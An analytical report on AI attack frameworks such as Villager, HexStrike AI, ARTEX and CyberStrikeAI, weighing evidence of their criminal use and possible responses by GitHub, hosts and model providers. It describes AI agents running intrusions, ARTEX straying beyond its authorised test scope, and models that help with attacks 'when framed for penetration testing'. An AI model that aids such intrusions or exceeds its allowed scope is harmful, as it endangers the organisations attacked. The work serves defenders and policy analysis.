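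Cyberspike's earlier product is harder to defend. It could record keystrokes, take over webcams and compromise accounts on Discord, a chat service. A company might want to test its defences against the first two, but few would hire someone to break into their staff's Discord accounts. Regalado and Rousseau found that parts of the product were identical to AsyncRAT, a free remote-control program popular with attackers. They also found almost no sign of business activity by the company that had registered Cyberspike's website. A tester who tried to vet Villager's makers, as Fortra vets buyers of Cobalt Strike, would have learned very little.

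### Four grades of evidence

Evidence that criminals use a tool comes in several grades, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Download counts | People or machines fetched the software | Curiosity, research, automatic copying |
| Forum talk | Criminals are interested in the tool, or want to seem so | Boasting, or a seller's pitch |
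| Samples on a malware-scanning site | Somebody had a copy | An upload by a researcher, a cautious company or the developer |
| Investigators' findings inside a victim's network | An intruder was there and left particular traces | An authorised test, or another tool that leaves the same traces |

Investigators have particular trouble reaching the highest grade with AI frameworks. Cobalt Strike puts a beacon on the victim's machine, where investigators can find it. A harness such as HexStrike AI can stay on the attacker's computer and direct common scanning programs, so the victim's records may show only the scanners. Investigators may need records from the attacker's server or a model provider to learn which framework directed them. A lack of confirmed incidents is therefore weaker evidence that HexStrike AI has not been misused than it would be for Cobalt Strike.

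### Villager's downloads

Regalado and Rousseau counted 10,030 downloads of Villager in its first two months. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Villager Pen Testing Tool Hits 11,000 PyPI Downloads* put the total at nearly 11,000. Neither number is a count of users, because one person may install a package many times and automated services download new packages to copy them or scan them for malware. After a warning appears in the news, some downloads will also come from security staff who want to examine the package.

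Villager's popularity doesn't seem to have been growing quickly. It had 10,030 downloads when Straiker published its analysis 50 days after the release, an average of about 200 a day. But during their investigation, Regalado and Rousseau observed a little over 200 downloads every three days, or about 70 a day. If both figures are right, interest was strongest soon after the release and had already fallen by around two thirds. The early downloads could reflect a burst of automated copying, or people who tried Villager once and stopped using it.

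### The Citrix claims

On 26 August 2025 the software company Citrix disclosed three flaws in NetScaler, equipment that many organisations use to give staff remote access. About a week later, Check Point Research's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (2025) described "dark web chatter" about using HexStrike AI to exploit the flaws. Check Point said the talk had begun within hours of the tool's release.

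Some forum users claimed to have already exploited the flaws, and some offered other criminals lists of NetScaler devices that seemed vulnerable. According to Check Point, the users said HexStrike AI cut the work from days to less than ten minutes. iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks* reported that Check Point's Amit Weigman had posted screenshots of the discussions, and it called the people in them "alleged threat actors".

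This is forum talk, the second-lowest grade. It is good evidence that some criminals had noticed HexStrike AI and thought it worth trying, but weak evidence that the tool worked. Someone selling a list of targets benefits from making the break-in sound easy, and the fact that a device seems vulnerable doesn't show that anyone has broken into it.

Attacks on NetScaler did happen, but they don't confirm the forum claims about HexStrike AI. Tenable's *CVE-2025-7775* explains that attackers were exploiting one of the three flaws before Citrix disclosed it, so they had evidently worked out how to exploit it themselves. Confirming the claims would have required linking a particular break-in to HexStrike AI, which Check Point's report didn't do.

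The claim became firmer as others repeated it. Check Point wrote that criminals had "claimed" to repurpose the tool, though it also referred to "real-world attacks". ThaiCERT, Thailand's national response team, then published a notice with a more definite title, *Hackers Exploit HexStrike AI to Breach New Vulnerabilities* (2025). *HexStrike AI Weaponized for Rapid Zero-Day Exploits Against Citrix Systems* (2025), an entry in the OECD's news-based monitor of AI incidents, states that attackers' use of the tool "directly led to" unauthorised access. In the headline of the news story listed under that entry, criminals only "boast" of this. A reader could easily take these reports for separate confirmations, but they appear to rest on the same forum posts.

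A company with a NetScaler device needed to install the patch at once, whether or not attackers were using HexStrike AI, because attacks had already begun. GitHub, which hosts HexStrike AI's code, had a harder choice because restricting the project would also hurt honest testers, and a few forum boasts are thin evidence of widespread abuse.

### Straiker's claim of use in the wild

Regalado and Rousseau of Straiker made a stronger claim about Villager, writing that finding the framework "in active use on VirusTotal" confirmed that attackers had already deployed such tools. But VirusTotal only scans files that people submit. The uploader may be a victim, but may equally be a researcher or a developer checking whether antivirus programs recognise a new product.

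The uploads the analysis describes in detail are also of Cyberspike's earlier product, not Villager. One, the installer for version 1.1.7, was uploaded to VirusTotal on 10 December 2023, the release date given on Cyberspike's website. An early customer or Cyberspike itself could have uploaded it that quickly, so the upload provides little information about victims. Regalado and Rousseau discovered Villager by examining internet addresses under Cyberspike's own domain, not by investigating a break-in, and they named no victim.

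Straiker did not report the kind of upload pattern that would be much better evidence of a campaign. If several companies had submitted copies of Villager from their own machines within a few days, and each copy had contacted the same unknown server, a campaign would be the most likely explanation.

The claim still spread, and Infosecurity Magazine quoted it without independent confirmation. The Hacker News was more careful and described criminal use as a concern. The OECD monitor's entry, *Chinese AI Tool 'Villager' Automates and Scales Cyberattacks*, classified Villager as an incident with "realized harm" but identifies nobody who was harmed. An AI system wrote the explanation for that classification, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's contents as its official view.

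### Straiker's forecast

Regalado and Rousseau also saw "a realistic risk that Villager will follow the Cobalt Strike trajectory", from legitimate product to criminals' favourite. Their title went further and called Villager Cobalt Strike's successor. They gave no date or measure of success for the forecast, so it is hard to say what would prove it wrong.

The comparison between Villager and Cobalt Strike was loose from the start. Criminals had to steal Cobalt Strike or deceive its vendor to get it, while anyone could get Villager for free from the day it was released. Villager is also meant to find a way into the target's systems, which Cobalt Strike is not. What Straiker calls Villager's command-and-control system mostly passes the operator's tasks to the AI agents.

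By late 2026 attackers had adopted AI frameworks, but Villager was not among those making headlines. In October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) described intrusions in which attackers used such frameworks to automate much of the work. In December, Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) identified ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI as key tools in attackers' operations. Straiker was right about the type of tool, but there is no comparable evidence for Villager, although some attackers may have used it without anyone identifying it.

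One possible reason is that people can easily switch between free frameworks. Someone who has Villager can try HexStrike AI the same afternoon. Villager also relied on a container that it downloaded from Cyberspike's server, so its users had to trust an obscure company with access to their machines and depend on it to keep the server running. Criminals may be as reluctant to do that as honest testers are.

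### HexStrike AI in 2026

The later evidence on HexStrike AI is much better. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported that an attacker with suspected links to China had deployed it against a Japanese technology company and a prominent East Asian cybersecurity platform. The attacker combined HexStrike AI with a memory system that recorded what the agent had learned about the targets, so the agent could choose its next tool by itself. A second framework, Strix, looked for flaws and checked whether they were real.

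This is much stronger evidence than forum talk, because Google identified real targets and described how the attacker used the tool. It falls short of the highest grade because Google described reconnaissance and the checking of flaws, but didn't say that the attacker got into either organisation or explain how it had observed the activity. The report independently confirms that a serious attacker took up HexStrike AI, but it doesn't help establish whether criminals had used the tool against Citrix equipment eight months earlier.

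A second case comes closer to a confirmed break-in. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking attacker who got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. Amazon's investigators found a server the attacker had left open to the public. It contained AI-written attack plans, source code and configuration files stolen from victims. This evidence is about as convincing as traces inside a victim's network, and it reveals more about the attacker's methods.

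Assured (2026), citing other researchers, reports that the attacker Amazon described was using HexStrike AI in December 2025. Amazon doesn't mention the tool. Within eight weeks the attacker had replaced it with a custom system called ARXON, which sent data from victims' networks to models such as DeepSeek and Claude and received step-by-step plans in return. The attacker may have switched after breaching the first firewalls, so HexStrike AI could have played some part in the campaign, but neither account establishes that it did.

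The campaign also looked very different from the forum boasts about Citrix. The attacker got into firewalls that had weak passwords, no second login step, and control pages that anyone on the internet could reach, without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls themselves. When the attacker tried harder methods on other systems, most attempts failed, often because the owner had installed patches. AI let one person or a small group attack a very large number of badly protected networks, but it didn't make them good at breaking into well-protected ones.

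The attacker used HexStrike AI only briefly, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to control such tools. If GitHub had deleted the project in February, the attacker would have lost little, having already built a replacement with AI's help. The companies whose models the attacker used were better placed to intervene, since they could have closed the accounts. The case also shows how much investigators depend on luck, because they learned about the attacker's tools through a badly secured server that a more careful attacker would not have left.

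### Who issued the warnings

Both 2025 warnings came from companies that profit when customers worry about AI attacks. Straiker's first recommendation was to install a gateway that inspects traffic between AI models and their tools, and the same page advertises the company's own products for protecting AI agents. Straiker also promoted a webinar about Villager and a term it had coined for this type of attack. Another technology company published Check Point's article on its website as a contribution from a business partner. But the article's most urgent advice was to patch the affected systems, which didn't require buying anything from Check Point.

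A commercial interest doesn't make a warning false, and Google and Amazon have one too. Amazon's post recommends several of the company's own security services, but it is more credible than the 2025 warnings because it gives dates and the number of compromised devices, and explains where the evidence came from. It also describes the attacker's repeated failures, which a company interested only in frightening its customers would probably have left out. Straiker's technical description of Villager is also more credible than its claim about attacks, because any researcher could download the package and check the description.

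## ARTEX: an open AI testing tool taken up by attackers

ARTEX is a free AI attack framework that spread widely among attackers in the second half of 2026. Its developer published it in July and withdrew it in October after reports of misuse, but thousands of new installations have appeared since. The evidence of misuse is much stronger than it was for HexStrike AI and Villager in 2025, because investigators have found ARTEX in break-ins, while the earlier warnings relied on forum posts and download counts.

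### From release to withdrawal

An account called Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub on 26 July 2026 under an open-source licence, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). The Wall Street Journal has identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer. Attackers were using the tool by August. On 8 October, Autumn-27 said the attacks had nothing to do with the author, who had built ARTEX for learning, research and authorised tests. Autumn-27 also said the project would get no more updates and would become closed source. At about the same time, the project's GitHub page stopped working.

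Most of the detailed reports came later. On 21 October Microsoft described an attack on the software company ConnectWise, and on 29 October the security company CrowdStrike described a campaign against more than 200 organisations. Google Threat Intelligence Group published its report on ARTEX and similar frameworks on 30 October, and the FBI issued an alert on 13 November. On 25 November Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups that had used it: Storm-0940, Storm-3358, Onyx Sleet, Pearl Sleet, Crystal Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. In Microsoft's naming scheme, "Typhoon" indicates a link to China and "Sleet" a link to North Korea.

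### How it works

ARTEX has no AI model of its own. The operator installs it on a server, connects it to an outside model, and types a goal into a web console. Planning agents divide the goal into tasks, and working agents carry them out with ordinary security tools. The agents share their findings and try another approach when blocked. In the campaigns investigators have documented, people still chose the targets and supervised the work.

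Autumn-27 said ARTEX was for tests with a defined scope, but it doesn't reliably stay within it. In *ARTEX, go hack yourself* (2026), Kevin Joensen of the Danish company Baldur Security reports that when he tried it on his own firm's domain, it soon began considering companies that only resembled the target. He also warns that an outdated DNS record could lead it to a stranger's server. XBOW blocks forbidden connections at the network level, and an honest tester using ARTEX would need to add something similar. The operator is also at risk. The Hacker News reports in *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026) that two security teams showed that systems under attack can compromise ARTEX itself.

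### What investigators found

Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft links to the Chinese state, broke into ConnectWise's cloud backup service and took over identities that the company's software uses to reach customers' systems. The group's AI agents then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants, the separate areas that a cloud service gives each customer.

Some readers will have mistaken those attempts for break-ins. One version of the alert, the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), states that the compromise "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants". The version reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) on 19 November refers to "attempted sign-ins", which matches Microsoft's account. Neither version gives a figure for how many sign-ins succeeded.

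Storm-0940 also moved quickly in several of these attacks, going from first targeting an organisation to privileged (administrator-level) access in under three hours. These were some of the fastest cases, not the average. The group also had a head start where it could use ConnectWise's identities, because customers' systems already trusted those identities.

The attacks on South Korean financial institutions did more measurable harm. The attackers, who wanted money, took personal information on about 67,000 people. The FBI credits CrowdStrike, the security company Zscaler, and CERT-EU, which handles cyber incidents for the EU's institutions. Companies supplied most of the case detail in the FBI's alert, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation of what they had already reported.

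*ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) summarises CrowdStrike's findings about a campaign by Vapor Panda, a Chinese group active since 2021. A single human operator directed ARTEX agents against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, in at least 14 countries over 11 days. At nine organisations, the attackers got far enough to plant malware, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). That is less than 5% of the targets, so most defences apparently held or the attackers moved on, but nine serious intrusions in 11 days is still a lot for one campaign.

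Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, followed a different operator from late October to mid-November. In *Agentic Attacks*, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) link this campaign, with varying confidence, to activity at more than a dozen organisations. In the one success they describe in detail, the attacker started with stolen credentials for a code repository and eventually got full control of a cluster of cloud servers. McCarthy and Ramati warn against treating all ARTEX activity as one campaign, because many unrelated people use the tool.

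### Whether unskilled attackers benefit

The FBI wrote that ARTEX lets attackers "with minimal technical expertise" carry out complex operations against many targets at once. Vapor Panda's campaign directly supports the claim about many targets. The claim about expertise is an inference with much less evidence, because the best-documented users are established groups. Microsoft found that the six groups it named used ARTEX to speed up work they already did.

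Some evidence suggests careless users. ARTEX's console was open to the internet by default, and McCarthy and Ramati found that many operators never secured it. But a skilled attacker in a hurry might also keep the default settings, especially on a server they planned to abandon within days.

Logs from attackers' own servers would be a better test. If an operator typed only vague goals and couldn't help when the agents got stuck, the framework probably supplied the skill. The attacker who breached hundreds of FortiGate firewalls earlier in 2026 fits this description fairly well, but wasn't using ARTEX. Unskilled people could plausibly do the same with ARTEX, but nobody has yet published good evidence of how often they succeed.

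### Why cheap persistence changes the targets

Like TrustedSec, Microsoft describes familiar scanning programs and web clients, and it saw Storm-3358 use ARTEX alongside conventional automated tools. But following up a lead now takes less effort.

An attack makes financial sense if the chance of success multiplied by the value of what's inside the system exceeds the cost of trying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thorough examination of a small company's ordering portal has a 10% chance of finding a way in. A skilled person needs 20 hours at $50 an hour, so the attempt costs $1,000 and makes sense only if the portal's contents are worth more than $10,000 to the thief. An agent does the same work with $50 of computing and an hour of human attention, which cuts the cost to $100 and the threshold to $1,000.

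The portals worth between $1,000 and $10,000 have become cheaper to attack, though they are no weaker than before. Probably far more systems fall in this range than above it, and security staff tend to give them less attention.

The FBI's list of systems that ARTEX is good at attacking is consistent with this. It includes supplier portals, the servers behind mobile apps, employee applications, old services, and software that departments set up for themselves. Breaking into one of these can also give an attacker more than the system's own contents, because a supplier often has access to a larger company's network.

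According to TrustedSec, though, repeated attempts make an investigation more accurate only when the model learns from the responses. An agent that repeats the same mistaken assumption 500 times spends more money without becoming more accurate. A long run also doesn't guarantee that the agent has examined everything, since some flaws depend on how a business works or what each type of user should be able to do.

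### Noise, and how much it helps defenders

The volume of ARTEX's activity is also its main weakness, because it leaves many traces. In one intrusion, Google's investigators saw the agents generate hundreds of logged events while trying to run commands on a web server. The agents that McCarthy and Ramati tracked guessed passwords in bulk, created test accounts and probed every page they could find. They also labelled their own work with words such as "pentest", which a careful human intruder would avoid.

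If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of raising an alarm, a patient intruder who makes 20 attempts has about an 18% chance of triggering at least one, while an agent that makes 500 has a more than 99% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, because a system that misses one suspicious request will probably miss similar ones, but making more attempts still raises the chance of an alarm.

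An alarm is useful only if someone acts on it in time, and three hours is less than half a working day. In December the FBI advised organisations to let their systems cut off stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards. This will sometimes lock out an innocent employee, but for most organisations that is much less harmful than losing control of the whole network. A hospital would need to be more careful about which machines it isolates.

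The attackers' labels are less dependable than the volume, because anyone can edit them. Justin Elze of TrustedSec wants defenders to block internet addresses more often, but that works less well against some of these operators. The attacker that McCarthy and Ramati followed sent almost every request from a different address and used more than 220 addresses against a single target. Limiting attempts per account, or how fast anyone can use a login page, would still slow the agents down because those limits don't depend on the address.

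### Copies after the withdrawal

An English translation of ARTEX appeared on GitHub on the day the original was withdrawn. By 24 November, nearly 18,500 users had bookmarked the translation and it had more than 6,900 forks, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). The original had received an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 bookmarks in ten weeks. The security company ReversingLabs examined 184 builds of the software and sorted them into 11 families, some with new names.

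The article also reports that the security company Intezer found 8,427 ARTEX consoles that anyone could reach from the internet in data from 1 June to 24 November. Of these, 7,596 first appeared after the original project was gone. Other counts are much lower. *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026), written for the internet-scanning company Censys, reports 1,465 in early November, and the FBI cited more than 1,600. Those counts cover consoles online at one time, while Intezer's total includes every console it saw in almost six months. Half of the consoles Intezer found stayed reachable for eight days or less. About 4,200 were online in the final week, which is the better number to compare with Censys's.

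These totals don't measure the number of attackers. Researchers and honest testers also run ARTEX, and a console that moves to a new address is counted twice. But the totals also omit consoles behind firewalls.

The figures also do not show that the withdrawal caused the growth, because ARTEX was already spreading quickly. Fewer than ten new consoles a week appeared in August, but about 830 had appeared by 8 October, so most came online in September and early October, at an average of roughly 150 a week. The rate then rose to between 900 and 1,300 a week. The withdrawal coincided with a wave of news coverage that publicised the tool, and growth might have been just as fast or faster without the withdrawal. The figures do show that withdrawing the original was nowhere near enough to stop the spread.

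People can also buy a commercial edition, ARTEX PRO. The FBI and Google both mention it, but neither names the seller. When criminals got hold of Cobalt Strike, its seller, Fortra, tightened its checks, went to court and helped the police. It isn't publicly known who could refuse a buyer or revoke a licence for ARTEX PRO, or whether the seller checks buyers.

Uncontrolled copying also endangers users. In November the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, reported that a ready-made package of ARTEX on Docker Hub, a site for sharing software, contained a backdoor that gave outsiders control of the user's computer. People had downloaded the package about 9,000 times. The group found no public report that anyone had used the backdoor, but a tester who installed the package could have exposed every client whose credentials were on the machine.

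### What GitHub could have done

GitHub could not have erased ARTEX, even if it had acted quickly. In May 2026 somebody published the source code of another attack framework on GitHub. The site apparently removed it soon afterwards, but other users had already forked it, and Datadog Security Labs had a copy to analyse. ARTEX was public for ten weeks before its developer withdrew it.

But GitHub could have made the tool harder to find. GitHub's best opportunity came with the English translation, which appeared after reports of abuse were public. The site's rules let it put a widely abused security project behind a login, or remove it as a last resort. Nine out of ten consoles in Intezer's data came online after 8 October, so restricting the most popular copy that month would have affected many people who didn't yet have ARTEX.

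Some of those people were honest testers, and determined attackers would have found another copy or switched to a similar framework such as PentAGI or Cairn. But Intezer found that none of the comparable frameworks was nearly as widely deployed, which suggests that popularity and convenience matter to people choosing these tools. A login requirement seems a reasonable first step because it would barely inconvenience honest users and would leave a record of who downloaded the code.

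At least in Britain, anyone who republishes ARTEX now also runs a greater legal risk than Autumn-27 did in July, because the October reports would make it harder for them to deny believing that criminal use was likely.

### The models attackers chose

ARTEX works with models from many companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. On the attacker-controlled installations that researchers analysed, Chinese models were the most common and DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. According to the FBI, this was because they are capable enough, are fairly cheap, and had no "observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing".

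The price of tokens alone might have been the deciding factor. In one Vapor Panda intrusion, the agents processed about 1.4 billion input tokens for planning. That would cost $140 at an illustrative price of 10 cents per million tokens, but $7,000 at $5 per million. At the higher price, many of the smaller targets would no longer be worth attacking.

The identity checks at OpenAI and Anthropic may have driven some attackers to weaker models, which would be a partial success, so attackers' preference for DeepSeek doesn't show that the checks failed. But the checks did little to stop ARTEX, because its users could switch models. The installations that researchers could examine may also overrepresent careless attackers, and more careful ones might have chosen other models.

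A thief can also use somebody else's account. Amazon found groups with links to China using ARTEX to steal the keys that give software access to AI models, then using those keys to search for more. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, quotes Amazon calling this "a self-sustaining operation". The attackers paid almost nothing for computing because the keys' owners were billed. Identity checks don't help much here, because the company checked the owner and not the thief. Spending limits would help, as would an automatic alert when a key normally used to process customer emails is used to scan networks.

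DeepSeek had more options. It could have looked for accounts on its own servers that were used to plan attacks, and closed them. An account that processes more than a billion tokens during a single break-in should be fairly easy to spot. For copies that people downloaded or used through another hosting company, DeepSeek's only option was to train the models, before release, to refuse to help with attacks, and users can often undo such training.

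Removing ARTEX would not have affected attackers who built their own set-up. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a Chinese-speaking attacker who ran DeepSeek through Hermes Agent, a general-purpose harness. The AI found targets and launched attacks on its own, though Unit 42 attributes the confirmed damage to the attacker's manual work. GitHub has no good reason to restrict a harness that most people use for ordinary office tasks, so in such cases the model provider may be the only company able to notice the misuse.

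### What server companies could have done

Hosting companies could have looked for ARTEX consoles among their customers, since researchers have shown that anyone can find the exposed ones by scanning. A similar approach took down most of the unlicensed Cobalt Strike servers that police identified in 2024.

ARTEX is a harder case because its licence lets anyone run it, so a hosting company needs more evidence than a console to show that a customer is doing anything wrong. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reported that at least a tenth of the consoles Censys found were on servers with other malicious tools. That would be about 150 servers, and a hosting company could reasonably start with those, asking each customer for proof of an authorised test.

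Speed would also matter, because half of the ARTEX consoles were unreachable after eight days, and many would be gone before a takedown at Fortra's average worldwide pace finished. It may be worth leaving some consoles online for a while if the police are watching them, because exposed servers have given investigators some of their best evidence. For example, McCarthy and Ramati used one operator's leaked logs to follow an attack from both sides.

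### The official warnings

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had warned on 3 November that AI would cause an unprecedented rise in incidents. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said this was "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could now find old weaknesses on a huge scale. Officials hadn't yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, as Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

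Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency identified ARTEX as the main framework of concern and attributed the low cost of attacks to cheap open models and illegal resellers of model access. None of the exploited weaknesses was new, and the tools gave attackers nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already get. According to CyberScoop, the agency thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

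The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said in early December that it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving ARTEX and four other frameworks, including HexStrike AI and CyberStrikeAI. The affected organisations included federal agencies, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. The Hacker News noted that CISA gave no count and didn't separate attempts from break-ins. CISA thought the frameworks had changed the pace of attacks and the number of targets, but not the techniques.

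On 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) called ARTEX "one example of a broader shift". The FBI uses "super intelligence" because an executive order directs it to use that term for AI, not to describe how capable these systems are. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports that the FBI added law enforcement to the list of targets but named no victims and announced no arrests. Some readers had also linked ARTEX to the mid-November technology outages, but Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence for this.

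The NCSC says good practice stops nearly all of these attacks, which is probably true of the attacks it saw. But an organisation has to apply good practice to every system it owns, including the ones it has forgotten, and those become worth attacking when persistence takes little effort. The FBI therefore tells organisations to start by listing everything they have on the internet, remove what they don't need, and replace permanent machine credentials with ones that expire quickly.

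The NCSC's judgement may also soon be out of date. On 1 December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, after two AI models had beaten the hardest practice network built by the UK's AI Security Institute. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the network contained no deliberately planted flaw, and that the NCSC now wants organisations to install patches within hours. Most ARTEX users in the autumn relied on much cheaper models than those two. If open-weight models reach the same level, attackers could connect them to the copies of ARTEX they already have, and some of the weaknesses exploited would then be previously unknown.

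The FBI also recommends that organisations run automated attacks on their own networks, since an annual test by people doesn't show how well they would withstand an automated attack. A large company can buy this service from Horizon3.ai or XBOW, but a small charity or local council may only be able to afford a free framework such as ARTEX.

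## CyberStrikeAI: bought by a security company, then withdrawn

CyberStrikeAI is an open-source AI attack framework that the Chinese security company ThreatBook bought in late September 2026. ThreatBook promised to keep the free version available, but withdrew it two months later because attackers were using it. ARTEX's developer had also withdrawn his tool after reports of abuse. ThreatBook, however, could have weighed the risk in advance, because researchers had already linked CyberStrikeAI to a large attack before the company bought it.

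### The record before the purchase

A programmer using the name Ed1s0nZ posted the first code for CyberStrikeAI on GitHub on 8 November 2025. Like HexStrike AI, it connects AI models to more than 100 existing security programs. The operator describes a target in ordinary language and gets back a structured report.

Amazon's investigation of the attacks on FortiGate firewalls early in 2026 led to the first link between CyberStrikeAI and a crime. Amazon shared the address of a related server, and Team Cymru, a company that analyses internet traffic, looked it up. Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* reports that the server displayed CyberStrikeAI's label and had exchanged traffic with FortiGate devices.

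This is good evidence that the attacker had installed the tool, but not that the attacker relied on it heavily. Traffic records show which machines communicated, not which program on the server sent the messages. Other researchers say the same attacker also used HexStrike AI and a home-made system called ARXON, and got into the firewalls because their passwords were weak. The headline of Briefly's *Open-Source CyberStrikeAI Deployed in AI-Driven FortiGate Attacks Across 55 Countries* could mislead readers into thinking CyberStrikeAI was used in all 55 countries, when Team Cymru had tied it to one server.

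Team Cymru also found 21 IP addresses running CyberStrikeAI between 20 January and 26 February, 16 of them in China, Singapore or Hong Kong. It described attack traffic from only one of them, so most of these servers may have belonged to honest testers or curious programmers. Team Cymru expected use of the tool to grow quickly.

Team Cymru's claims about the developer need more caution. It assessed that the developer, Ed1s0nZ, had "some ties" to the Chinese government. It pointed out that Ed1s0nZ had submitted CyberStrikeAI to a project run by Knownsec, a company reported to work for China's security ministry and army. Ed1s0nZ had also advertised an award from a national vulnerability database that the ministry oversees, and later deleted the reference. The award suggests that the developer reported flaws to a government body, but it doesn't show that the government ordered, paid for or directed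 CyberStrikeAI.

### The sale to ThreatBook

ThreatBook, founded in 2015, sells threat intelligence, meaning information about attackers and the servers they use. *ThreatBook acquires CyberStrikeAI in red team push* (Veloso, 2026) reports that the company said CyberStrikeAI had more than 6,600 bookmarks on GitHub and was running in more than 2,300 networks. ThreatBook planned to keep investing in the free version, add controls against misuse, and sell an enterprise edition to companies that wanted to test their own security.

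Its chief executive, Xue Feng, argued that such capabilities "should not be confined solely to cybercriminals" and other attackers. This common argument for publishing attack tools rests on the assumption that criminals already have them. Veloso's report of the deal doesn't mention the FortiGate attacks.

### What a buyer should check

A company that buys an attack tool takes on the risk that strangers are using it for crime, which an ordinary review of accounts and contracts won't reveal. CyberStrikeAI's history suggests several checks for buyers.

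Team Cymru found servers running CyberStrikeAI by searching for a label that the tool displays. To learn who was running it, a buyer could have repeated that search in September and compared the results with records of attacks. ThreatBook was unusually well placed to do this, since it advertises that it identifies more than 80 million malicious addresses every day. The comparison would miss operators who hid their servers, but many matches would have been a clear warning. A buyer should also ask how the figure of 2,300 networks was reached and whether the same data show whose networks they are.

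A company that buys an open-source project typically gets its name, its main GitHub page and the right to decide what goes into future versions. It can't recall copies that people already hold, and because the licence generally permits copying, ThreatBook could hardly sue over them as Fortra did over Cobalt Strike.

Customers will install CyberStrikeAI inside their networks and give it passwords, so an independent team should search the code for backdoors. The buyer should ask the developer directly about the links that Team Cymru described, since foreign customers will ask about them too. The buyer also needs to know whether the developer will keep working on CyberStrikeAI or is free to publish a rival.

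Before the sale, a buyer should decide how much abuse would lead it to withdraw the free version, and who will track that abuse. ThreatBook's promise to maintain the free version was reported on 2 October and lasted less than eight weeks. Attacks with AI frameworks became much more prominent in that time, so the company may have had good reason to change its mind. But if it had set a threshold beforehand, it could have told users from the start when it might withdraw the free version.

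A bad record isn't necessarily a reason to refuse the deal. If ThreatBook had refused, the tool would have stayed with a pseudonymous developer who didn't vet anyone. A buyer with a reputation to protect can be an improvement, especially if it closes the free version immediately.

More people bookmarked CyberStrikeAI while it remained available after the sale. Before the sale, it had gained fewer than 150 bookmarks a week on average. An archived copy of its page from 10 October shows more than 7,400 bookmarks, about 800 more than ThreatBook reported when it announced the purchase. General interest in AI attack tools was rising that autumn and could explain much of the increase, but the publicity around the purchase probably contributed.

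### Safeguards in the operator's hands

The free version had some safeguards. Its README, the introductory page of a code project, warned people to use it only on systems they owned or had explicit permission to test. According to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026), the developers also described a single "auditable workspace" with human oversight, stored evidence and a way to replay the agents' actions.

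In an honest test, these features let a tester stop a risky action before it damages the client's system, prove afterwards what the agents did, and show the client how to reproduce a flaw. If something breaks during the test, the record helps establish whether the tester caused it.

None of them restrains an attacker. Whoever runs CyberStrikeAI controls the server that holds the log, so an attacker can keep, edit or delete it. If anything, a good log helps an attacker resume an interrupted job or hand it to a colleague. Human oversight doesn't restrain an attacker either when the intruder is the person approving each step.

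A log works as a control when someone other than the operator receives it and can act on it. A bank could have CyberStrikeAI send a record of every action to a security team that the testers don't manage, and that team could stop a test that went outside its scope. A vendor that hosts its tool can block forbidden connections itself, as XBOW does. A log that only the operator receives may help the police if they seize the server, but by then the break-in has usually happened.

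ThreatBook promised further controls in the free version, but anyone with the source code could remove them or keep using an earlier version without them. Safer defaults, such as making the agents refuse any address outside the written scope, would still have helped careless but honest users.

### Misuse reported in the autumn

The Russian security company Kaspersky published the most detailed account of an attack before the withdrawal. In early November it described a campaign against educational organisations in several African and Latin American countries. After breaking in, the attackers used CyberStrikeAI to go from reconnaissance to full control of the domain, the system that manages an organisation's accounts and computers. ebizLatam's *Kaspersky detecta robo de datos en redes educativas* (2026) reports that the data theft took less than 60 minutes.

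Kaspersky's researchers wrote that the program planted on a victim's machine "ceases to be a simple tool for executing the operator's commands". An AI agent could choose some of the next steps itself. This evidence is much stronger than the FortiGate link because it describes what CyberStrikeAI did in the attack, not just that it was on the attacker's server.

Microsoft added a second case on 1 December, five days after the withdrawal. *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026) described attackers who had broken into an internet provider. Decipher reports that the attackers were searching subscriber records within seven minutes of the first command investigators recovered, and had reached three more servers within 13 minutes. The provider contained the attack within a few hours. These times exclude any earlier preparation, so the whole operation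 may have taken much longer.

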